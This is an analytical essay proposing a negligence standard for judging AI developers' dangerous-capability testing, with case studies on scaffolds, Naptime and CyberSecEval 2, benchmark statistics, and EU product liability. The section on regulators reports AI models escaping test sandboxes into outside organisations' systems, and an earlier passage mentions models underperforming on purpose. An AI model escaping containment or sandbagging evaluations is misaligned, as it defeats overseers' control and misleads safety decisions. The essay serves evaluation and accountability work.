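# Reasonably available elicitation techniques as a standard for judging AI developer negligence

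## Elicitation, later scores and the question of fault

Companies that build large AI models run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things like break into computer networks or give real help with a biological weapon. The results depend on the tester as well as the model. Elicitation is the work testers do after training to bring out a model's abilities, such as writing better prompts, supplying tools, building a program around the model, letting it try again, or training it a little further. Under-elicitation occurs when testers leave out techniques available to them and so measure less ability than the model would have shown. It usually comes to light later, when someone else uses the same model differently and gets a much higher score.

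The higher score may mean that the developer was careless or that somebody has since invented a better method. The idea of a reasonably available technique offers a way to tell which. A technique was reasonably available if, on the testing date (the day the developer finished the evaluation), people in the field knew of it, this developer could have used it, and the risk justified the effort and expense. The reasoning comes from negligence law, but engineers and regulators can use it without a lawsuit.

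OpenAI bases a model's safeguards on the capability thresholds it reaches. Its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, put the model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and at High for biological and chemical threats. If poor testing makes a model score too low, a developer could release it with weaker safeguards than it needs.

### How testers bring out a model's ability

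A tester might ask a model to find a password hidden on a practice server. The easiest elicitation technique is prompting, in which the tester tells the model to list the programs running on the server and write a plan before it begins. The next easiest is giving the model tools. With a command line, it can inspect the server instead of guessing what is on it. The tester can also have the model write ten candidate attacks and keep the one that works, or have a second copy of the model check the first copy's plan for mistakes.

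*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists all of these and adds the scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. On the practice server, the scaffold would run each command the model writes, return the error message and prompt it for another command, perhaps a hundred times. Google's Project Naptime did something similar for bug-hunting in 2024. According to AISI, research indicates that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

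Fine-tuning goes further because it changes the model itself. The tester briefly trains the model on solved exercises and tests it on new ones. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats this as the main alternative to prompting and scaffolding, and as a possible remedy when a model might be underperforming on purpose.

When a model gets several attempts at each task, testers usually report pass@k, the share of tasks it solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of solving any task on a single attempt, and the attempts are independent, then pass@1 is 30% and pass@4 is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. The higher score comes from using more test-time compute, meaning computation done while the model works on a task, and not from any improvement in the model.

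The software developer Simon Willison reports a current score of this type, 99.2% within four attempts for GPT-6 Astra on a test of reverse-engineering software. A much stricter rule counts a task only if every attempt succeeds. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra under that rule, 62.5% over five attempts on a set of spreadsheet and report questions. The invented model with the 30% chance would score under 1% if it had to succeed on all four attempts. The stricter rule suits work such as accounting, where every answer must be right. For most tests of dangerous ability, pass@k is more informative because an attacker needs only one success.

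### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal. Nothing in it is dangerous, but it provides a very clear example of a score changing with the setup. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one setup and 70.3% with another. Both are verified results from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, as Mowshowitz quotes them in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

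The lower score comes from the standard harness, or scaffold, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The higher score comes from a harness adapted to OpenAI's software. This harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The adapted run cost about $4,100, compared with about $24,200 for the standard run.

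ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two harnesses more fully for the predecessor model. With the standard harness, the model's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed, but with the adapted harness they stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. A tester who had only the standard harness would have concluded, mostly wrongly, that this model depends heavily on reasoning effort.

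Both scores are valid, and ARC Prize's testing policy is to report them separately, since the standard harness compares models on equal terms and the adapted one measures how well a model does with the features its maker built for it. A developer who wants to know whether a model is dangerous should care more about results from an adapted harness, because attackers will use whatever features they can get.

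Only some adapting is fair, and ARC Prize had already argued with OpenAI about the limit over an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI then ran the model itself with retained reasoning and condensed context and got 38.3%. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that a harness custom-made for the benchmark is off limits, but that general settings open to every customer are fair. Chollet was discussing a puzzle benchmark, but whether a technique was already available to everyone matters just as much in tests for dangerous capabilities.

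A safety evaluation aims to put an upper bound on what attackers could achieve with a model. Redwood Research describes elicitation as substituting a red team (people who play the attacker) for the real attackers. If the team is at least as capable as they are, its best result should be that upper bound. But elicitation methods keep improving after the test, so a low score that was sound at the time can be out of date a year later. Because a red team cannot stand in for everything the research community will later publish, Redwood Research recommends repeating the evaluation as scaffolds and training methods advance.

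### Negligence and product liability

Negligence is the part of civil law that deals with harm done through carelessness. Textbooks such as *20.3 Negligence Torts* list four things a claimant has to prove: duty (the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care), breach (the defendant failed to act as a reasonable person would), causation (the breach caused an injury) and harm (the injury amounts to real damage). *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies the same scheme to AI developers and notes that its application can vary widely.

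Breach depends on what a careful person could have known when acting. In a well-known English case, two patients, Roe and Woolley, were left paralysed after spinal anaesthetics on the same day in October 1947. The hospital stored its glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The medical profession knew of this danger by the time the Court of Appeal heard the case in 1954, but not in 1947, so the court found no negligence. By the same reasoning, an elicitation technique that first appears in September is not evidence that a test completed in March was careless.

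However, ignorance is no excuse if a competent expert would have found out, because the law treats people as knowing what they ought to have discovered. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge. The level of expertise required of a developer is less settled. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues for a "reasonable AI developer" standard, which would require developers to act as a prudent expert would, and points out that a company's internal safety reports can serve as evidence of what it knew. Following common practice does not always protect a defendant. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 American decision that faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver, although going without one was common.

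Under strict product liability, a maker is liable for the harm a defective product causes even if the maker took every care. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares this to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is responsible for anyone the tiger hurts, whatever precautions the owner took. Under such a rule, the quality of a developer's testing would hardly affect the outcome, though it can matter where the law lets a maker argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. It is also unclear whether an AI model is a product. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) cites one legal scholar, Cole, who thought product law "partially applicable at best" and preferred to treat AI as a service.

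### The four questions

Applied to a later, higher score, the standard comes down to this:

1. Did this technique cause the rise?
2. Was it known at the testing date?
3. Could this developer have used it?
4. Was it worth its cost, given the risk?

Suppose a developer finishes testing on 1 March. Its model solves 12 of 100 hacking exercises, with one attempt at each and no command line. In September a university group runs the same model on the same exercises with a command line and a simple loop that returns error messages, and it solves 47. When the group removes the command line and the loop, the score falls back to 12, so the technique accounts for the rise. Researchers had published it two years before the developer's test, and the developer's own programmers used it every day. The model already worked with command lines, and adding one to the test would have taken two days of an engineer's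 time and $3,000 of computing, which is little compared with the damage a capable hacking tool can do. The developer therefore looks careless for testing without the technique.

Changing one fact could undermine the case. If the group had tested an updated model from August, and the March version still solved only 12 with the command line, the technique would not have caused the rise, and the comparison would show no fault in the March test. It would also show no fault if the gain came from a search method that the group devised in July, because nobody could have known about that method in March.

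A published method may still be unavailable to a developer. For example, the developer might have known of a method that had been public since January but been unable to use it, because it relied on a specialised model that a rival company kept to itself and that the developer could not rent or rebuild.

Cost is the hardest factor to judge. Suppose the score of 47 took 20,000 attempts at each exercise and $6 million, and the developer's trial runs in February had shown almost no gain between ten attempts and a thousand. Given that evidence, it was sensible to stop at a thousand, even though the later attempts turned out to matter. Stopping there might well not have been sensible if the exercises had concerned a pandemic virus, because greater possible harm justifies spending more on testing.

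Question 1 is only about the score and does not settle legal causation. Someone suing the developer would still have to show that the low score led to an injury, for instance by showing that the developer would have held the model back had it seen the 47, and that the attacker could not have done the damage without the model. Questions 2 to 4 are all relevant to breach.

### Courts and regulators in late 2026

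As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have applied a test like this to an AI developer's evaluations. Case law on harm from AI is thin. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* predicts that people who sue AI companies will rely on product design and the company's statements about safety, and expects the law to stay unsettled until appeal courts rule. A published low score on a dangerous task is arguably a statement about safety, so elicitation could come up in such a suit.

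Two official inquiries do look at how companies conduct their tests. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Twelve days later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

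The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the investigation focuses on whether the companies took reasonable precautions, and that the FTC has previously used its powers against firms that failed to take reasonable measures to secure customers' data. This is probably the closest American practice comes to the four questions, but the reported demands do not mention elicitation. The FTC had announced no formal action by early November, and Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) notes that an investigation is not an accusation.

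The European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against the same two companies in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

Both inquiries arose from containment failures. During cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude entered three organisations' systems after a misconfiguration gave it real internet access. Under-elicitation is nearly the reverse problem, since it means a test brings out too little of what a model can do. The inquiries could still address it. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that the Commission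 also wants to know whether the companies had sufficiently assessed the risks from their models' capabilities.

How far European law applies to testing is disputed. Both companies have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, but some lawyers hold that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during the test phase but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, if the model stayed contained during a test, the Commission could presumably act on poor elicitation only once the developer released the model.

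## What caused the later score to rise

The first of the four questions is whether the technique caused the rise. A higher score is not enough to show that it did, because later testers usually change several things at once. They may have used a newer version of the model, different tasks, a different scoring method, more attempts or a different agent design (the scaffold and its tools). Any of these can raise a score, but only more attempts and a better agent design count as elicitation.

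CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce published scientific results from a paper's code and data. The Princeton team behind it first reported a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 using its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, and it scored 78%. According to the team's post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, eight of the remaining failures were correct answers that the grader had rejected, and one task had become impossible. Correcting for these problems raised the score to 95%.

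At least 17 of the 53 points between the 42% and 95% scores came from the grading rather than the scaffold. The 42% run had gone through the same faulty grader, so it may have deserved a higher score too. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, later repaired the benchmark and retested Opus 4.5, which scored 82.1% in CORE-Agent and 89.7% in Claude Code. The gap between the two scaffolds had shrunk from 36 points to less than 8. But the tasks had also changed, and only the Claude Code run had a reasoning budget, so it is hard to say how much of the original gap the scaffold caused.

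### The date-restricted re-run

Judging the developer's test requires a comparison in which only the elicitation changes, and in which the elicitation is no newer than the test. A date-restricted re-run provides this. It is a new test of the same model that uses only techniques and tools that existed at the testing date. The quantity wanted is

gap = score in the date-restricted re-run − score the developer reported.

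In the hypothetical hacking case, the developer reported a score of 12 from its March test, and the university group later got 47 with techniques that were already public in March. Suppose a security company then gets 70 in December with a search method invented in July. A re-run limited to techniques that existed in March would still give 47. Only the 35-point gap between 12 and 47 is therefore relevant to whether the March test was careless, because the other 23 points came from the later method.

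A sound re-run starts by repeating the original test in the same way. If this does not reproduce the reported score, the model, the tasks or the scoring has probably changed, and the tester needs to find out which before trying anything new. The tester should then score both runs by the same rule, rescoring the old answers if the old rule was faulty. Using a faulty scoring rule may also be careless, but it is a different fault from poor elicitation.

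The re-run must also use the scaffold version from the testing date, because companies update scaffolds such as Claude Code all the time. Any helper model inside the scaffold must be equally old.

Hindsight is harder to keep out of a re-run. The people doing it usually know which technique worked, and they may adjust it until it works on exactly these tasks. Nadgir and colleagues describe how developers who work against a fixed benchmark change prompts, time limits and recovery rules after seeing failures, which partly fits the agent to that benchmark. A re-run team can limit this by developing its prompts on separate practice tasks and running the original tasks only once. It still has the advantage of knowing which technique to try, whereas the developer may have had twenty plausible ones and no way of telling which would help.

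METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) is an example of careful checking. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. Critics suspected that its simple general-purpose scaffolds made models look weaker than Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex would. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with both kinds of scaffold and read the transcripts wherever the specialised one did much worse. In some of those cases, the scoring program had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR rescored them, looked for cheating, and ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code again with 32 million tokens instead of 8 million in case it had run short. It found no significant difference for either model, so a technique that seems certain to help may add nothing.

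### Project Naptime and CyberSecEval 2

The best-documented case in cybersecurity began in April 2024, when *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) published Meta's tests of whether language models can exploit software flaws. In June, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, ran two of those tests with an agent they called Naptime.

One test concerns buffer overflows, which happen when an input is too long for the memory a program has set aside for it and spills into the memory next to it. The model reads the program's source code and has to supply an input that overwrites a number stored nearby. It gets 0.5 for changing the number and 1.0 for changing it to the required value. The other test, which Glazunov and Brand call advanced memory corruption, covers a wider range of memory bugs. The model scores 1 if it makes the program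 crash and 0 if it doesn't.

Meta's prompt contained the whole program and required a single answer in a fixed format, with no room for reasoning. Glazunov and Brand thought this was unrealistically difficult. Their agent lets the model browse the code, run Python scripts, and watch the program in a debugger. Each attempt can take up to 16 steps, and a separate component checks whether the program crashed.

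A log they published shows the difference on one challenge. Under Meta's prompt, GPT-4 answered with a short row of Bs followed by As. In Naptime, it read the program function by function, found that any text of more than 32 characters would overflow, and built such a text in Python. That input failed because the program expected another number before the text. Under Meta's prompt, it would have been the final answer. In Naptime, the debugger returned the error message, the model added the number, and the program crashed.

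The scores for GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest performer on buffer overflows, were as follows. With several attempts, the best one counts.

| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's paper | 0.05 | 0.16 | – |
| Meta's prompt repeated, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Meta's prompt, better crash detector, 1 attempt | – | 0.32 | 0.26 |
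| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts (better detector for memory corruption) | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 10 attempts | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

Glazunov and Brand first repeated the old test and got results close to Meta's. This is reassuring because the model version and the tasks could also have changed. Meta's paper names GPT-4 Turbo but doesn't give the dated version. The tasks may have differed because Meta's instructions for running the test, *Vulnerability Exploitation*, have users first generate the challenges at random.

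The announcement's summary is less reliable than its tables. It gives the memory corruption result as a rise from 0.24 to 0.76, but GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper, so the 0.24 is presumably another model's score. It also compares the best of many attempts with Meta's scores, which are averages over repeated queries.

### Scoring, sampling and the agent

Much of the memory corruption result comes from how the test was scored. A program can keep running after it corrupts its memory, so a test that only counts crashes can miss a successful attack. Glazunov and Brand added AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory. GPT-4 Turbo's score then doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, with the same prompt and still only one attempt.

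A second scoring problem had inflated the scores. Many of the generated programs contained a function that crashed on any unexpected character, so the model could pass without finding the memory bug. When Glazunov and Brand removed this shortcut, Naptime's score with 20 attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The fair baseline for the 0.55 is 0.26, the score on the repaired tasks with the better detector and one attempt. Elicitation therefore added 0.29, about half of the 0.60 rise from 0.16 to 0.76.

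On buffer overflows, almost all of the rise comes from sampling and the agent, but each one's share depends on which is added first. If a tester starts from 0.02 and first allows 20 attempts, the score rises by 0.18, and adding the agent then raises it by another 0.80. If the tester adds the agent first, the score rises by 0.69, and the extra attempts then raise it by 0.29. On the memory tests, starting from the score with the better detector, the shares vary much more with the order.

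| Test | Agent added first | Agent added second | 20 attempts added first | 20 attempts added second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Memory corruption | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Memory corruption, shortcut removed | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

On the original memory corruption tasks, the agent raises the score by 0.04 or 0.34, depending on whether its effect is measured with or without the extra attempts, because each makes the other more effective. Repeating a bare prompt mostly produces more guesses of the same type, while a single run of the agent tends to follow one idea, which may be wrong. Over twenty runs, the agent can follow different ideas, as Glazunov and Brand intended.

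Averaging over the possible orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value, gives 0.19 to the agent and 0.25 to the attempts for the original memory corruption tasks. This shares credit fairly but is not much use for judging a developer. For that, it is better to start with what the developer actually did and add only what was available at the testing date. A developer that had made 20 attempts without an agent would have missed a gain of 0.34, and one that had used the agent once would have missed 0.40. If it had done neither and only repeated attempts were available, it would have missed 0.10, however well the agent did later. If both were available and it used neither, it would have missed the full 0.44, and there would be no need to divide that gain between them.

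The agent gives the model room to reason, tools, and feedback from the program, and Glazunov and Brand did not test these changes separately. Letting the model reason before it answers takes almost no effort, while building a debugger interface takes substantial work, so it would be useful to know how much of the 0.69 came from reasoning alone. Small changes can have large effects. On the buffer overflow tests, the prompt did not include an instruction to look for a vulnerability. Adding one sentence with that instruction raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to 0.72 with 20 attempts.

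Some of the agent's gain also comes from extra computing. One Naptime attempt can use 16 steps, so the nearest comparison is with 20 bare answers rather than one. On buffer overflows, the agent still scores much higher, 0.71 to 0.20. On memory corruption, it scores lower, 0.36 to 0.42, and the two tie at 0.32 when the shortcut is removed. Even this comparison favors the agent, because one of its steps can contain far more text than a bare answer. Doubling the limit to 32 steps raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.60 to 0.76 on the original memory corruption tasks.

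The 0.20 score for repeated bare answers on buffer overflows came entirely from half-marks, which a model could earn by producing an input of about the right length by chance. The model therefore half-solved about 40% of the tasks and fully solved none. Glazunov and Brand expected the score from this approach to level off around 0.50 however many attempts they allowed.

A cleaner experiment would test every combination of techniques, so that anyone could calculate how much each one contributes, whatever order they are added in. Few people do this, and it quickly becomes expensive, since five techniques that can each be on or off make 32 combinations. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes that researchers rarely ask directly how much of a gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the model. The paper varies the two independently on a fixed set of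 tasks.

### The same technique in different models

Re-running a test on a different model is a poor substitute for re-running it on the original. With one attempt at the buffer overflow tests, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 0.69 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 0.39, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's by only 0.03. Glazunov and Brand think that smaller models cannot reliably chain all the tool calls the agent requires. With one attempt at the memory corruption tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower with the agent than without it, at 0.26 instead of 0.28.

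Newer models' scores vary as much between scaffolds. On the original CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 scored far higher in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, while the older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher in CORE-Agent. On the repaired version, Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in CORE-Agent and 94.9% in Codex, while Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent and 92.3% in Claude Code.

Scaffolds with equal scores can also differ on individual tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and a third scaffold, OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 solved every task in at least one of the scaffolds that Nadgir and colleagues tried with it. An attacker who can switch scaffolds would care more about that combined result than about any single score.

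Scaffolds can also raise a score by leaking answers, which has nothing to do with the model's ability. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing only the scaffold changed GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267 on a set of customer-service tasks. It also mentions earlier work on the same benchmark that found one official scaffold gave the model worked examples overlapping with the test.

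### How much of the difference could be chance

Many agent tests use few tasks, so a few lucky results can look like an effective technique. The repaired CORE-Bench has 39 tasks, each worth 2.6 percentage points. Nadgir and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals, which are ranges of true success rates compatible with the result. For Opus 4.5, the range is 67.3% to 91.0% in CORE-Agent and 76.4% to 95.9% in Claude Code. These overlap so much that the scaffold may have made no difference. For GPT-5.4, the ranges are 36.2% to 66.1% and 83.1% to 98.6%. These do not overlap, and chance does not plausibly explain the difference.

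Neither Bhatt and colleagues nor Glazunov and Brand state how many tasks each average covers. With 100 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between two mid-range scores would be roughly 0.13 either way. The agent's 0.04 on memory corruption would then be indistinguishable from zero, while its 0.34 would be clearly distinguishable. With 25 tasks, the margin would be about 0.26, and only the largest differences would exceed it. Comparing both set-ups task by task on the same tasks usually narrows the margin.

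METR used the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing results, to count how often one scaffold beat the other. Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of samples for Opus 4.5, or about half. Codex beat METR's other scaffold in 14.5% of samples for GPT-5, which leans against Codex but is not statistically significant. These results cannot prove that the scaffolds are equal, but they make a large benefit from the specialised ones unlikely.

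Chance also affects the developer's low score. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, treats the claim that a model lacks an ability as a hypothesis to test statistically. The developer picks a success rate p that would be worrying and asks whether the results rule it out. If the true rate is p, the model fails all n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and by the usual convention the results rule out p if that probability is below 5%. Ruling out a success rate of 5% then takes 59 straight failures, and ruling out 1% takes 299. Thirty straight failures are still compatible with a true rate of over 9%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several well-known negative findings rested on too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

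A developer that runs too few trials can therefore report too low a score even if it left out no technique. If running more trials in the same set-up gives the higher score, the technique did not cause the rise.

More tasks do not cure every kind of uncertainty, as Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found across 22 agent benchmarks. They measured how reliably a benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out terms that shrink as tasks are added, the formula is

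reliability = V / (V + W/s),

where V is the variation due to lasting differences between models, W is the variation due to some models suiting some scaffolds better, and s is the number of scaffolds. If V and W are equal and the testers use two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + ½), or about 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks. In the real data, infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. Their formula is about rankings, but the same problem affects a re-run. Ten thousand tasks in one scaffold measure very precisely what the model can do in that scaffold, and leave open what it could have done in another that was equally available.

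### Whether the gap would have crossed a risk threshold

A gap between the reported score and the re-run's score can be real and large without affecting what the developer did next. If the developer's rule was to add safeguards at a score of T, the gap could have changed that decision only if the reported score was below T and the re-run's score is at or above it. Suppose T was 50 in the invented case. The reported 12 and the re-run's 47 are both below 50, so the developer would have released the model with the same safeguards either way. However, because of chance, a score of 47 on 100 exercises has a 95% range of about 37 to 57, so the true rate could well be above 50.

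Any safety margin also matters. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that a developer who relies on a model's inability to do harm should show a large margin, because later scaffolds may make the model more capable. If the developer in the example had promised to act on any score within 10 points of the threshold, the score of 47 would have triggered the safeguards.

Few thresholds are defined by a score on a single test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that thresholds can be fairly abstract and that tests can only approximate them. Testers can't ethically check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they might test whether the model helps people pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. A 30-point rise on such an exam may or may not mean that an amateur could now succeed. The best way to judge whether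 the rise would have mattered is to look in the developer's published framework and internal records for how it turned scores into decisions at the time.

The Naptime results changed the score much more than the conclusion about risk. Bhatt and colleagues set no threshold. They concluded that models had some way to go before doing well on the benchmark, and that current models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. Naptime's perfect score on buffer overflows disproved the first claim for at least one part of the benchmark, but did little to weaken the second. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought models needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect a security researcher's daily work. Real research requires finding the right place to look in a huge program, whereas the test programs were tiny and always contained a bug.

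The case also cannot show how well Meta tested its own models, because GPT-4 Turbo is an OpenAI model that Meta had included for comparison. Meta's Llama 3 70B was among the better models in the original test, but Glazunov and Brand did not run Naptime on it.

Meta's next round of tests is closer to a release decision. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 405B in July 2024 and found that it beat GPT-4 Turbo on the exploitation challenges by about 22%. They still used a single prompt, cited Naptime's better results, and left tools and scaffolds to future work. In a separate test, the model issued commands to attack a Windows server over 85 runs, and every attempt to exploit a flaw failed. Wan and colleagues judged the risk of autonomous attacks low because of these limited abilities, but warned that people who invested in better prompts, fine-tuning or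 an agent framework might get better results. Repeating the server test with stronger elicitation would test that judgement directly.

They found that Llama 3's risks were comparable overall to those of other leading models. Better elicitation can change a comparison like this by raising some models' scores more than others, as Naptime did. On buffer overflows, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.01 with the bare prompt and 0.04 with the agent, while GPT-4 Turbo rose from 0.02 to 0.71. When all the scores are close to zero, one model may appear no more dangerous than another only because the test is too hard for both.

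A developer still can't treat a low score as the limit of what its model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a test result as a lower bound. The model can do at least that much, and nobody knows how much more. A developer that designed its safeguards only for the measured level would be making a mistake, even if its elicitation was excellent for its time.

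### When the original model no longer exists

Disputes about old tests may come up years later, after the company has withdrawn the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a shutdown date of 26 March 2026 for a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo and 23 October 2026 for the April 2024 version. GPT-5, which METR used in its comparison only this February, follows on 11 December. After a shutdown, the model is no longer available through the standard interface, although OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity. An outsider trying to find out how much of Naptime's gain came from reasoning alone would now need OpenAI's help.

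A court or regulator could start by asking the developer to run the missing tests under supervision. The developer may have kept the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, after closing public access. Models with published weights, such as Llama 3, are easier to test because anyone with a copy can still run them.

Investigators can answer part of the question from saved records, without using the model. If the tester kept every answer, they can run those answers through a better crash detector and measure exactly how much the scoring affected the result. If there are 20 saved answers for each task, they can also work out what the score would have been with 5 or 10 attempts. The records cannot show how the model would have used a tool it never had. The best evidence for that is other people's work with the same model around the testing date, especially published results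 with and without the technique.

If none of this is possible, a tester can try the technique on several similar models from the same period and report the range of results. If every model gains 30 points or more, the original would very probably have gained as well. But on the first version of CORE-Bench, switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code changed the scores of four Claude models by about −10, +14, +18 and +36 points. A tester who had only the first three results would have had no reason to expect a gain as large as the fourth.

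## What product liability law counts as knowledge available at the time

A re-run can show that a technique would have raised the developer's score, but not whether anyone knew of the technique at the time of testing. Makers of drugs, asbestos and blood products have similarly argued in court for decades that nobody could have discovered the danger when they sold the product, and judges have had to decide what knowledge to count against them.

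European product liability is strict, but a producer can avoid liability by proving that the knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence. Showing that it took care is not enough. What the rest of the industry did is irrelevant, and the cost of finding the defect probably is too.

The defence first appeared in Article 7(e) of Directive 85/374, the product liability law that European governments agreed in 1985 after the thalidomide scandal. It covers defects that nobody could have discovered, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the producer put the product into circulation. The preamble lets countries drop the defence if they think it restricts consumer protection too much.

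The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 law. Its Article 11(1)(e) keeps the defence but widens the relevant time from the moment of sale to include the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control.

### Which models and countries the new law covers

The new directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so a model that went on sale in Europe in November 2026 stays under the 1985 law. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, which some law firms' guides still give. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. Giving an older model a command line might be such a modification if it raised the level of risk and the developer had not foreseen it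 in its first risk assessment.

The new directive lists software as a product, which settles part of the old argument over whether AI is one. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), software includes cloud services, and companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers. Bare source code counts as information, not a product. A file of model weights without a surrounding program could arguably count as either. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform for England and Wales, is asking about AI models separately from AI systems.

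Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use purely for work, or the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. A company can't claim if an attacker wipes its servers, but a patient could have a claim if the attack shut down a hospital and they were harmed as a result.

A directive takes effect through national laws, which are due by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished in the summer. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Other countries will almost certainly be late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) found in early November that 13 countries, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Matheson's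 *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although its government says it will meet the deadline. In a country that misses the deadline, judges must read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured person generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company.

Article 18 also allows countries to opt out of the development-risk defence. A country that already denies the defence can keep doing so if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. A country that wants a new exclusion must limit it to specific categories of products, justify it by the public interest, and normally wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion.

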